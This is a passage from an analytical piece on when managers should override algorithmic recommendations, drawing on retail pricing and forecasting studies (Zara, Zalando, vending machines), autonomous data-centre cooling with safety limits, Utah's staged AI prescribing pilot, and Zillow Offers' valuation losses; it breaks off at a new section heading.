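A merchant's changes improve the algorithm's forecasts only if they remove more error than they add. Suppose a forecast is always off by 10 units, too high as often as too low, and the merchant always adjusts it by 10. An adjustment in the right direction removes the error, and one in the wrong direction doubles it to 20. Measured by squared error, the merchant has to choose the right direction 75% of the time to break even. If the adjustments are 5 units instead, the merchant breaks even at 62.5%.

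The merchants in the 2025 experiment met this standard overall, but not for all types of products. The appendix by Kesavan and colleagues covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants' adjustments cut the squared forecast error by about 61% for growth products and left it almost unchanged for established ones. The top 10% of products by the previous year's earnings accounted for 66% of the total profit gain, while adjustments lost money on some of the low earners.

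Adjusting only the top 30% would have produced about 107% of the gain from adjusting everything, with far less work. That figure comes from picking the groups after seeing the results, so a company should expect somewhat less. Still, the merchants spread their effort too widely. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82% of the higher earners and 79% of the lower earners.

### Markdown advice at Zara

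When managers can ignore a system, many of its recommendations never take effect. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, first tested software for setting clearance prices in its Belgian and Irish stores in 2008. Caro and Gallien (2011) report that clearance revenue rose by about 6%. Zara then extended the software to other countries and left the final price to each country's manager.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines what Zara's managers did with the advice during the winter sales of 2010, when the company operated in 56 countries.

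| Manager's decision | Countries where Zara owned the stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The software often advised keeping a price unchanged for another week, and managers often cut it anyway. The median recommendation was no markdown, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%. A manager who waits can still cut the price the next week, but one who cuts too early can't reverse it, because Zara's rules don't allow a clearance price to go back up.

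The managers' pay depended on revenue, which the software also maximised, so conflicting incentives probably don't explain the overrides. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the managers were still following their old rule of cutting prices if stock would otherwise last beyond the end of the sale. Where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock would last raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points. Leftover clothes are easier to see than the revenue lost by selling them too cheaply.

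When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores overrode the recommendations more often, and franchise managers did so slightly less often. Managers of Zara's own stores may have returned to their old habit of merging price groups to save work, while franchise managers may have let the software do more of the work.

Zara then began showing managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which had no clear effect. A year later it added the manager's own result from the same week of the previous year, and franchises' compliance with the advice rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores. The company introduced each change everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised test. Compliance rose by 15 points among the least compliant quarter of franchise managers and fell by 5 among the most compliant quarter, although some movement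 towards the average would have happened anyway.

None of this shows what an average override cost Zara. The 6% gain is the difference between the new process and the old one, and some of the managers' overrides may well have been right.

### Price cuts at Zalando

Zalando, a large online fashion retailer, can estimate the value of its managers' price overrides because it blocked some of them. Its algorithm sets most prices without approval, but category managers can propose deeper discounts. These discounts accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

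*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked managers' price cuts at Zalando. The first covered only the half of the cuts that Zalando's own forecasts ranked lowest, and the managers did not know about the experiment. The second covered the whole range of cuts. The table shows how blocking the cuts changed the results for products that would otherwise have had one.

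| | Lowest-ranked half | All price cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the experiment | 32,897 | about 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | no significant change |

The 237% is probably relative to a very small base, because the blocked discounts had been selling a lot of clothes for little profit. In the second experiment, blocking the better-ranked half of the discounts reduced profit, so Zalando would do best to keep those and block the rest.

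The cuts were bad partly because managers gave a product the same discount in every country, while the algorithm set prices for each country separately. A manager might be right that a coat was going out of fashion in Germany and still lose money by discounting it in Norway.

Two weeks is a short test for seasonal clothing. A coat that doesn't sell at the higher price may need a deeper discount in January, and that loss would fall outside the experiment. A company trying to gain customers might also accept lower profit in return for the revenue from the discounts.

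In more recent tests at Zalando, algorithmic pricing did better than manual pricing. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports 23 comparisons in 12 European countries, with 6% more profit from the algorithm. The company now uses it for most of its algorithmic pricing in sales campaigns. The comparisons do not show whether the algorithm would do even better with a few well-chosen overrides.

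These accounts also leave out the effect on customers, who may save money when an override costs the shop money. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a laboratory experiment, found that people's choices about whether and how to use a pricing algorithm can greatly weaken its tendency to raise market prices, and sometimes reverse it.

### Why people override

The best reason to override a recommendation is private information, meaning relevant information that the manager has and the model lacks. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) studied a chain that gave some of its managers order recommendations based on a simple moving average. Managers often ordered popular items early or in larger amounts, and in interviews they said they expected increases in demand that the recommendations did not yet reflect.

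The convenience stores also give an idea of how much time review takes. The recommendations cut managers' daily ordering time by 36.5% and improved product availability without extra stock. Full automation could save at most the remaining 63.5% of the original ordering time.

People who know something an algorithm doesn't often use that knowledge badly. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in which people blended their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they knew anything useful. A shop manager who did this might move every forecast 30% of the way towards their own guess. The manager would then adjust too much on an ordinary day and too little on the day of a street festival that the model has no data on.

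Managers also override recommendations when their goals differ from the model's objective. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* describes grocery managers who override orders meant to reduce waste because their stores' performance measures penalise empty shelves. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports on managers who decided what to stock in both company-owned and independent stores. They overrode the model about equally often for each, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores were downward, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. The independent owners preferred to carry less stock, and the managers often left out products that would probably have sold.

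The company can remove overrides like these only by changing what it rewards or what the model optimises, not by adding training data. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* takes the second approach at a supermarket chain, using managers' consistent changes to the system's advice to improve the system.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) say in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that it is especially common after people learn that the algorithm makes mistakes. This is a problem for retailers because every forecasting model makes visible mistakes. A manager who remembers the system ordering 200 umbrellas in a dry week may stop trusting it, even though the manager's own orders would have been worse over the year.

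When people reject a recommendation, it can be hard to tell whether they distrust the algorithm or know something it doesn't take into account. Category managers at Zalando said in interviews that they doubted the algorithm partly because they couldn't see how it worked. A field study by Liu and colleagues (2023), summarised in the special issue's introduction, found that ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow advice on where to wait if it contradicted their own experience, which may sometimes have been the better guide.

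### Limiting overrides to the useful ones

A good restriction on overrides has to save managers' time as well as prevent their mistakes. In the example of 1,000 orders, a filter that blocked half of the bad overrides and none of the good ones would raise the total from $9,280 to $9,630. That is still less than the autonomous system earns, because managers would go on checking every order. If they checked only the 200 orders they now change, the total would be $10,030.

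The simplest restriction is a cap on the number of overrides. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a cap with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. Some workers could not override the restocking system, some could do so freely, and some could reduce the recommended stock of at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but cut sales by 1.19%. With the cap, inventory fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall, because workers chose better products to override. The benefits were greatest for growth-stage products, as with car parts, and for machines looked after by experienced workers.

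The financial gain from the cap may be small. For example, a machine might sell $1,000 of goods a month at a 30% margin and hold $500 of stock, which costs 2% a month to finance and store. Unrestricted overrides would save about $0.20 a month in stock costs but lose $3.57 in profit. Capped overrides would save $0.13. The cap would be worth more if the stock spoiled quickly, but most of the benefit in this example comes from stopping unrestricted overrides, which a complete ban would also do.

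A cap on overrides could also block corrections when the company most needs them. Suppose managers may override only 50 of the 1,000 orders, and a shift makes the model lose $6 on each of 300 orders. The autonomous system would earn $8,200. Managers who could fix all 300 would bring the total to $9,280, as before. With the cap, they could recover only $300 and would still spend $500 on checking, leaving $8,000, the lowest of the three totals. A company with a cap therefore needs a way to lift it quickly when such a shift occurs.

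Zalando's ranking has a related weakness because it uses the company's forecasts to judge managers who disagree with the algorithm. This worked well in normal conditions, but after a concept shift the forecasts may be wrong in the same way as the prices, and the filter could then block overrides from the managers who had noticed the change. Letting through a small random sample of blocked overrides would show whether the ranking still works.

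A simpler option is to restrict overrides by product. In both car-parts experiments and the vending experiment, people helped most with growing products, so a retailer could let managers adjust those and automate the established ones. The direction of a change is a less reliable guide. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually improved accuracy, while upward ones were more likely to reduce it. Yet when the vending workers could override freely, their downward changes reduced sales. A more accurate forecast may not increase profit, because running out of a product can cost more than having one left over.

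Telling people which inputs the model uses is easier than imposing any of these limits. In the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, it helped people judge when to act on their own knowledge. For example, a manager who knows the model already uses the weather forecast has no reason to adjust for rain again.

Strict limits on overrides can also reduce the number of people who use the system. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output even slightly. This matters where use is voluntary, as it was for Zara's franchises. Suppose a tool adds $1 to the value of each order, and 60% of shops would use it without a right to override. If allowing overrides cuts the gain to $0.78 because of bad decisions but raises use to 90% of shops, the average gain per order across all shops rises from $0.60 to about $0.70, before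 the cost of review.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which human involvement increases uptake but lowers accuracy. However, in Yang and colleagues' (2025) field experiment on investment advice, involving a human adviser increased clients' use of AI advice without making the advice worse.

### Loan decisions

A field experiment in lending helps show whether the retail results apply elsewhere. Wang and colleagues (2025) had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together, varying how much information the decision required and whether the evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. In all four versions, the evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone.

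As in retail, the evaluators added value by disagreeing with the algorithm selectively. They did best when they noticed inconsistencies in its assessment and overruled it for that reason. This doesn't require private information, because the inconsistencies can be visible in the output itself. A retailer could look for similar signs, such as a recommendation to order more of a product whose sales forecast has just fallen.

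The average result was better than in several of the retail experiments, possibly in part because each decision involved more money. A $20 check costs little compared with a $10,000 loan but would wipe out the profit on a $10 order. If one check in 100 prevents a $5,000 loss, each $20 check saves $50 on average, so lenders can afford to review cases that a shop should leave to the model.

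## Data-centre cooling: from recommendations to direct control

Cooling a data centre involves hundreds of small decisions a day, and most save too little to justify a person's review. In 2016, Google had a system that advised operators on these decisions. By 2018, the system was setting the controls itself, because operators had found the advice too much work to carry out. Google's published figures fit the simple explanation that people can't follow such advice all day, but they don't show whether direct control saves more energy than advice followed fully.

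### A decision every five minutes

Servers turn electricity into heat, and a cooling plant uses water to carry that heat outside. Chillers (large refrigeration machines) cool the water, pumps move it, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Programmed rules normally choose each machine's setpoint, a target such as a water temperature. Running the towers harder uses more power but reduces the power the chillers need. The best balance between towers and chillers depends on the weather, the amount of heat and which machines are on.

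*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory version. Google and its AI company DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out recommendations that would break operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and made the changes.

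In the later version, which Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain, the operators supervise a loop that runs without them:

1. Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot of the plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
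3. The system discards actions that break the operators' safety limits or have uncertain results, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's local control system checks that action against its own limits.
5. If the action passes, the local system carries it out.

DeepMind and Google later used a similar algorithm in other buildings. According to Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ten neural networks score up to 100,000 combinations of settings each time. The standard deviation of their ten predictions, called the spread here, measures uncertainty. For every quantity with an upper limit, an action must satisfy

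predicted value + spread ≤ limit

The system then usually picks the remaining action with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and spread.

### Why operators wanted to hand over the controls

The operators had learned from the system's recommendations, for example that spreading the cooling load over more machines saves energy. But they told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save as much energy without operators carrying them out by hand.

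A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, so an operator who spent one minute checking each would be busy for almost five hours. The savings per decision are also small. If a plant uses 1,000 kW on average and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, five minutes of cooling costs about $6.70. A 13% saving is worth $0.87, which barely covers the $0.83 cost of a one-minute check by an operator at $50 an hour.

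Operators who acted on the advice only a few times a day would lose part of the saving. If they followed it for eight hours a day, a 40% saving during those hours would average about 13% over the full day. An autonomous system that saved 30% all day would save more than twice as much overall, even though its advertised percentage is lower.

### Why the 40% and the 30% can't be compared

| | Advice (2016) | Direct control (2018) |
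|---|---|---|
| Where | One live data centre | Several data centres |
| Compared with | The same site with the recommendations off | Past performance before AI control |
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | Energy used per unit of cooling |
| Operating limits | Limits on temperature and pressure | Deliberately narrow |
| Improvement | 40% | 12% at launch, about 30% nine months later |

The choice of baseline alone could reverse the comparison between advice and direct control. Suppose cooling used 100 units of energy before any AI and 60 when operators followed the advice. If Google's past performance means the original 100, direct control cut energy use to about 70, which is more than cooling used under the advice. If it means the 60, direct control cut it to about 42.

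The 40% is also a share of a fairly small amount of energy. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the energy used for everything except computing. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.12, that would reduce the building's total energy use by only about 1.6%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim in 2018, partly because it wasn't reproducible.

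Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12% to 30% to more data, as training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million over the same period. But their graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure, and they don't explain whether it includes months before direct control began. If it does, the figure would have kept rising as those months dropped out, even without further learning. For example, with a steady 12% improvement before direct control and a steady 30% after it, the average would climb from 12% to 25.5% in nine months.

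### Where the extra value could come from

The most obvious advantage of direct control is that it can change settings more often, but the added benefit shrinks quickly as the interval gets shorter. Suppose the best water temperature changes by 1°F an hour, each setting is right when made, and the energy wasted is 0.5% times the square of the error in degrees. If the setting changes every h hours, the average waste is 0.5% × h²/3.

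| Time between changes | Average energy wasted |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10.7% |
| 4 hours | 2.7% |
| 1 hour | 0.2% |
| 5 minutes | 0.001% |

Hourly changes would give nearly all of the benefit in this example. Faster control matters more when demand jumps suddenly, as it can when people arrive at an office. Luo and colleagues note that demand in Google's data centres tends to be fairly stable, so acting every five minutes probably helped less there than acting consistently at all hours.

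Some actions should be infrequent. In the buildings Luo and colleagues worked on, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the order in which chillers took turns could change only every few weeks.

Finer adjustment is a separate source of savings. In one building, the usual rules kept the temperature of the water going to the chillers constant. The AI system varied it and set it lower on average, which was associated with lower total power use. The system could also change up to a dozen settings together. An operator could apply a single recommended setting by hand, but would struggle to keep adjusting that many at once.

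None of the energy figures include labour savings. For a small plant, these could matter more than the electricity savings, although someone still has to supervise the system and repair its data.

Direct control also produces better training data. Luo and colleagues started with less than a year of records from a system run by ordinary rules, which had kept many settings the same. A model trained on these records could predict energy use well from the weather and load while ignoring the settings, which made it useless for choosing them. Training only on data from the AI system worked better for some of the relationships between settings and energy use, even though the rules had produced about ten times as much data as the AI system. The AI system deliberately tried a promising but uncertain action 5% of the time, which gave the model more varied examples.

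This feedback effect is much less harmful than the one in hospitals because the cooling system logs every action and gives it to the model as an input, so the model can learn each action's effect.

### Two trials in commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their system with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. The system cut energy use by about 9% at a university cooling plant and 13% at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers call its outputs recommendations, but it ran autonomously once an operator had switched on AI control.

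These are better comparisons than Google's. Each trial lasted three months, and the AI system and the ordinary rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Engineers had also tuned the rules beforehand, so the savings over a typical, poorly tuned plant might be larger.

The averages may still overstate the electricity saved. The system saved the highest percentage when the weather was cool and the load was low, because there is little to adjust when machines run near full capacity. Luo and colleagues weighted each set of conditions by the time spent in it. If they averaged percentages, as their chart suggests, an hour at low power counted as much as an hour at high power. Suppose a plant spends half its time at 200 kW, where the system saves 20%, and half at 800 kW, where it saves 5%. The time-weighted saving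 is 12.5%, but its electricity use falls by only 8%.

The savings grew during at least one trial. More data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may all have contributed, but their effects can't be separated in that trial.

The equipment also changed. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and mineral deposits build up, then improve immediately when cleaned, and temperature sensors drift. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI system learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F without wasting energy on extra cooling.

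This correction could become a fault if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, because the same setting would then produce water at 47°F, two degrees above the limit. Luo and colleagues retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far, but each day adds only about 300 examples to the roughly 10,000 from each earlier month. The model might therefore take a while to unlearn the old relationship. They did not measure how quickly it adapted, because comparing versions would have taken more time than the trials allowed.

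Moving the system to another building also took a lot of work. The team chose 50 of 176 available measurements, wrote tests of whether the model had learned how the equipment behaved, and turned the managers' informal rules into exact limits. A checklist from the first site made data cleaning much quicker at the second. In a small building, the engineering could still cost more than it saved, as it did for the bakery's vision system.

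### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the two Trane trials as its evidence that reinforcement learning (learning which actions work from their results) can run commercial cooling, but doesn't consider them a broad, lasting rollout. It leaves Google's data centres out of that evidence because public sources haven't established which kind of controller Google used, though Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's.

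*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports energy savings of 14% to 21% in a production data centre. The system learned from existing records rather than by experimenting on the plant, which is safer but works only if the records are varied enough. These savings are hard to compare with the 9% and 13% from the Trane trials without knowing how well the previous controls were tuned.

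*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, shows why energy savings should be reported alongside temperatures. A learned controller that adjusted the coolant but not the valves cut cooling power at the computers by 13% compared with standard rules, but the share of time at an ideal temperature fell from 77% to 65%. When the controller could also adjust the valves, it cut cooling power by 10% and kept the temperature in range as often as the rules did. These were benchmark runs, so they don't show how well the controller would work with a failing pump or a badly calibrated sensor.

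Little evidence from working plants has been published so far. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review from September, finds that this evidence has lagged behind the development of algorithms and that researchers rarely connect a forecast's accuracy to the energy it saves.

### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard in these systems reduces how much energy they can save. Google at first restricted its system to a narrow operating range and planned to widen it later. Gamble and Gao acknowledge the trade-off but don't estimate the savings lost.

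Luo and colleagues' AI system had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. Some were stricter than the managers needed. Several times, the ordinary rules produced actions that the AI system would also have chosen if its limits had allowed them. At other times the limits conflicted, leaving no permitted action. The team fixed these problems by reviewing the limits with Trane, which took a lot of time but could recover savings without making the plant less safe.

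Allowing for uncertainty has a cost even when the limits are right. Here are three made-up actions for a plant with a water temperature limit of 45°F:

| Action | Predicted temperature + spread | Predicted power + spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 + 0.3 = 44.5°F | 510 + 10 = 520 kW | Chosen |
| B | 44.4 + 0.4 = 44.8°F | 500 + 35 = 535 kW | Permitted |
| C | 44.7 + 0.6 = 45.3°F | 480 + 10 = 490 kW | Rejected |

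If the predictions for C are exactly right, rejecting it wastes 30 kW, or about 6% of the power A uses. If the water would have reached 46°F, the safeguard has prevented a breach. More data should reduce the spread and let the system use more of the permitted range, which is one way learning could have raised Google's savings.

The last safeguard is a return to the ordinary control rules. Google's operators can switch back to them at any time, and the system does so automatically if it breaks a safety limit. In the Trane trials, someone had to restart AI control by hand after such a switch. If the AI were off for one day a week, a 13% saving would average about 11%. That is a small loss for a fallback that keeps the building cool and lets a company try direct control before it fully trusts the model.

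### A staged handover for acne prescriptions

Utah is using numerical targets to decide when an AI system can act with less supervision. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which its app examines photographs of a patient's face and a medical questionnaire, then prescribes acne treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's three stages:

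| Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or escalation | None given |

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The system becomes autonomous in the second stage, although physicians still see every case.

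Google gave its system full control within narrow limits and planned to widen them, while Utah keeps the limits on an acne-prescribing app fixed and reduces the checking. The app can prescribe only eight topical treatments, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It must also turn away or refer children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

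Labour cost is again a strong reason to hand control to the model. The app costs patients about $5 a month. If a physician earns $200 an hour and takes three minutes per case, two approvals cost $20, or four months of subscription. Having physicians review only 10% of prescriptions lowers the average cost to $1 per prescription.

The targets are reasonably good at catching common mistakes but poor at catching rare harm. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 500 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 500 patients. If 10 of a month's 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a random 10% sample also has about a 35% chance of missing all ten, though the chance of this happening three months in a row is only about 4%. These risks are reasonable to accept for acne creams because serious harm is unlikely. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles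 Times that he doubts AI tools can meet the standards required to practise medicine alone.

A large total can also include little evidence about some kinds of decision. In a separate Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot could originally advance to its next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, so most of the evidence for using the AI on a rare drug could have come from a common one. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medications.

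Feedback is slower in medicine than in cooling. A power meter shows within minutes whether a new setting works, while acne patients report progress weekly. Returning to human control is also harder. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must go back to having physicians review every case. At 5,000 prescriptions a month and three minutes each, that takes 250 hours a month, up from 25 when physicians review a tenth of them. Google's ordinary cooling rules can take over immediately at any scale, but Nolla would have to find the other 225 hours of physicians' time or make its patients wait.

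## Zillow Offers: a price estimate that became a purchase

An overpriced house purchase can't be reversed within minutes like a bad setting in a cooling system, because the company has to find another buyer. In 2021, the American property website Zillow bought thousands of houses at prices that often started from an automated valuation. It closed the business that November, after cutting the recorded value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter. Valuation errors that had cost Zillow nothing on its website became expensive once they affected what it paid. It is less clear how much of the loss came from the models, because former employees allege that managers raised offers above what the models and analysts recommended.

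### The same valuation with money behind it

The Zestimate is Zillow's public estimate of a home's value, which the company calculates for more than 100 million American homes. If it is wrong, the owner can ignore it. In 2018, Zillow launched Zillow Offers and became an iBuyer, a firm that uses algorithms to make quick cash offers for homes, then repairs and resells them.

GeekWire reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market, meaning that half the estimates were within 1.9% of the sale price. That is accurate enough for a curious owner, but Zillow wanted its return per home to stay within 2% of breaking even, according to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors suing the company. Its average sale price in the third quarter of 2021 was about $387,000, so a 1.9% error is about $7,400, almost all of that 2%. The error figure also comes from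 homes that already had an asking price, which are easier to value than unlisted homes.

The Zestimate estimates a home's current value, but before buying, an iBuyer has to predict what the home will sell for several months later, after repairs. Even a model retrained often enough to track current prices can get that forecast wrong.

### How much of the offer was automatic

*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) describes how Zillow originally arrived at its first offer on a home. The order takes the investors' allegations as true. An owner who liked the Zestimate asked for an offer, and a pricing expert adjusted the figure. Other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change meanwhile. If the owner wanted to go ahead, Zillow inspected the home and subtracted the cost of repairs to reach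 a final offer.

In February 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that the Zestimate would be the initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities. Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) put the number of eligible homes at over 500,000. That number had reached about 900,000 by June, still less than 1% of the homes with a Zestimate.

The court's order describes this as removing the pricing expert. KVIA reported that an employee still inspected each home, so Zillow never bought a house on the public estimate alone. Analysts also kept pricing homes in a spreadsheet that year, and it is unclear how many of the homes Zillow bought were priced each way.

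Where an expert no longer reviewed the valuation, the seller was the first person to judge it. Sellers had good reason to reject an offer that was too low, but no reason to point out one that was too high.

### From too few homes to too many

Early in 2021, Zillow's offers were too low because house prices were rising faster than its models had predicted. As a result, it earned about 5.5% per home before interest in the first quarter but bought fewer homes than planned. The shortfall in purchases was a problem because Zillow aimed to trade 5,000 homes a month by 2024.

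Purchases then rose from 1,856 homes in the first quarter to 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter, so its inventory grew by more than 6,600 homes. At the average sale price, the third-quarter purchases came to about $3.7 billion, more than the $3.2 billion in cash and investments that Zillow had left at the end of the quarter. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* lists this need for capital among the reasons for the closure.

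In October, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations and a lack of operational capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). It also planned to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion.

On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It took the $304 million write-down because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down was about $31,000 per home bought in the quarter, or 8% of the average sale price.

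Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had not bought yet. It could have corrected a bad estimate on its website overnight, but it had already signed contracts to buy these homes. According to the investors' complaint, it bought 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter.

### Why sellers accept the wrong offers

Adverse selection occurs when the people who accept a deal are disproportionately those whose deals the other side has priced badly. Suppose the errors in an iBuyer's offers are spread evenly from 10% too low to 10% too high, and that owners know what their homes are worth.

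1. Across all its offers, the iBuyer's average error is zero.
2. Owners who get a low offer turn it down and sell elsewhere.
3. Owners who get an offer at or above the true value accept it.
4. The accepted offers are between 0% and 10% too high, so the iBuyer overpays by 5% on average.

The usual accuracy figure, the median error, would not show this. It ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low, and it is 5% both for all the offers and for the accepted ones.

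For a home worth $300,000, the iBuyer pays $315,000 on average. If prices fall by 3% before it resells, it gets $291,000 and loses $24,000, of which $15,000 comes from adverse selection and $9,000 from the market. On 10,000 homes it would lose $240 million, before repairs and other costs. Buying more homes doesn't reduce either loss per home, because sellers reject the low offers that would have offset the overpayments, and a fall in the market affects every home.

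A rising market can hide the problem. If prices had risen by 6%, the same home would have sold for $318,000 and the purchase would have looked sound. But the loss can appear even when prices rise. An iBuyer that adds 4% to its offers for expected growth is three percentage points short if prices rise by only 1%.

iBuyers can protect themselves by offering less than their estimate, and some owners will accept less than their home is worth in return for a quick sale. The table extends the example to include both.

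| | Deducted from the estimate | What owners give up for speed | Offers accepted | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Ordinary market | 5% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Hot market, where any home sells quickly | 5% | 0% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Hot market, every offer raised by 7 points | −2% | 0% | 60% | 6% |

In the hot market, the iBuyer buys half as many homes and starts to overpay for them. Raising every offer restores the volume but makes the total overpayment nearly six times as large, because the iBuyer then buys more than twice as many homes and overpays by more on each.

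Zillow's executives defended the accuracy of its offers with figures from homes it had not bought. Its chief analytics officer said in February 2021 that when owners turned Zillow down and sold elsewhere, the price differed from its offer by less than 1%. In the basic example, declined offers are 5% too low on average. If Zillow's declined offers were about right, its accepted offers may well have been too high. (Owners also decline for reasons other than price, and if price hardly mattered to them, accepted and declined offers would have similar errors.) Zillow could measure what its errors cost only from the resale prices of the homes it bought.

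Those prices arrive late, like the labels for many other models. Zillow had bought thousands more homes by the time it could learn from the ones it bought in spring.

### What iBuyers chose to buy

iBuyers seem to know that they are vulnerable to adverse selection. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied deeds and listings from Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta from 2013 to 2018. The records include several thousand purchases and sales by Zillow and four other iBuyers, though Zillow had only just started.

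The iBuyers resold homes for about 5% more than they paid. Most of this spread came from paying 3.6% less than the price of similar homes nearby, a discount of about $9,000 on an average house. They also sold for about 1.6% more than other sellers did. The spread excludes the fees iBuyers charged and their spending on repairs, staff, taxes and borrowing, so it is not a profit margin.

Buchak and colleagues fitted a simple pricing model to home sales from before iBuyers existed and used the size of its errors to judge which homes an algorithm can value well. Homes on big plots, for example, were hard to price. iBuyers bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to price, even in areas where they were active, and earned their lowest returns on the harder homes they did buy. They also preferred homes that were likely to sell within three months.

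An iBuyer could value homes more accurately by taking longer over each one, but its customers want to sell quickly. Buchak and colleagues built a model of the housing market to estimate how much accuracy and speed each matter.

| iBuyer in the simulation | Share of home sales |
|---|---|
| Closes in 15 days with accurate valuations | about 5% |
| Equally accurate but 10 days slower | under 1% |
| Equally fast but much less accurate | under 2% |
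| Closes in 90 days | 0% |
| Houses tenants in its homes until they sell | about 14% |

Even perfect technology would raise the share to only 20%. An empty house earns nothing while it is for sale, and nobody is there to notice problems such as a leaking roof.

The simulation may also explain Zillow's losses. When homes sell in about 30 days without an iBuyer's help, only owners of flawed homes still want to sell to one. The iBuyer's share drops to almost nothing, and about 80% of the homes it judges sound have hidden problems. In June 2021, the typical seller found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues conclude that iBuyers should have been shrinking while Zillow was expanding.

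The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, but hidden defects can't account for the size of the loss. In the simulation, a flawed home needs only $1,490 of extra repairs. Even if every home Zillow bought had such flaws, they would explain only about a twentieth of the $31,000 write-down per home. Most of the loss must have come from overpaying for sound and flawed homes alike.

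### Who or what set the prices too high

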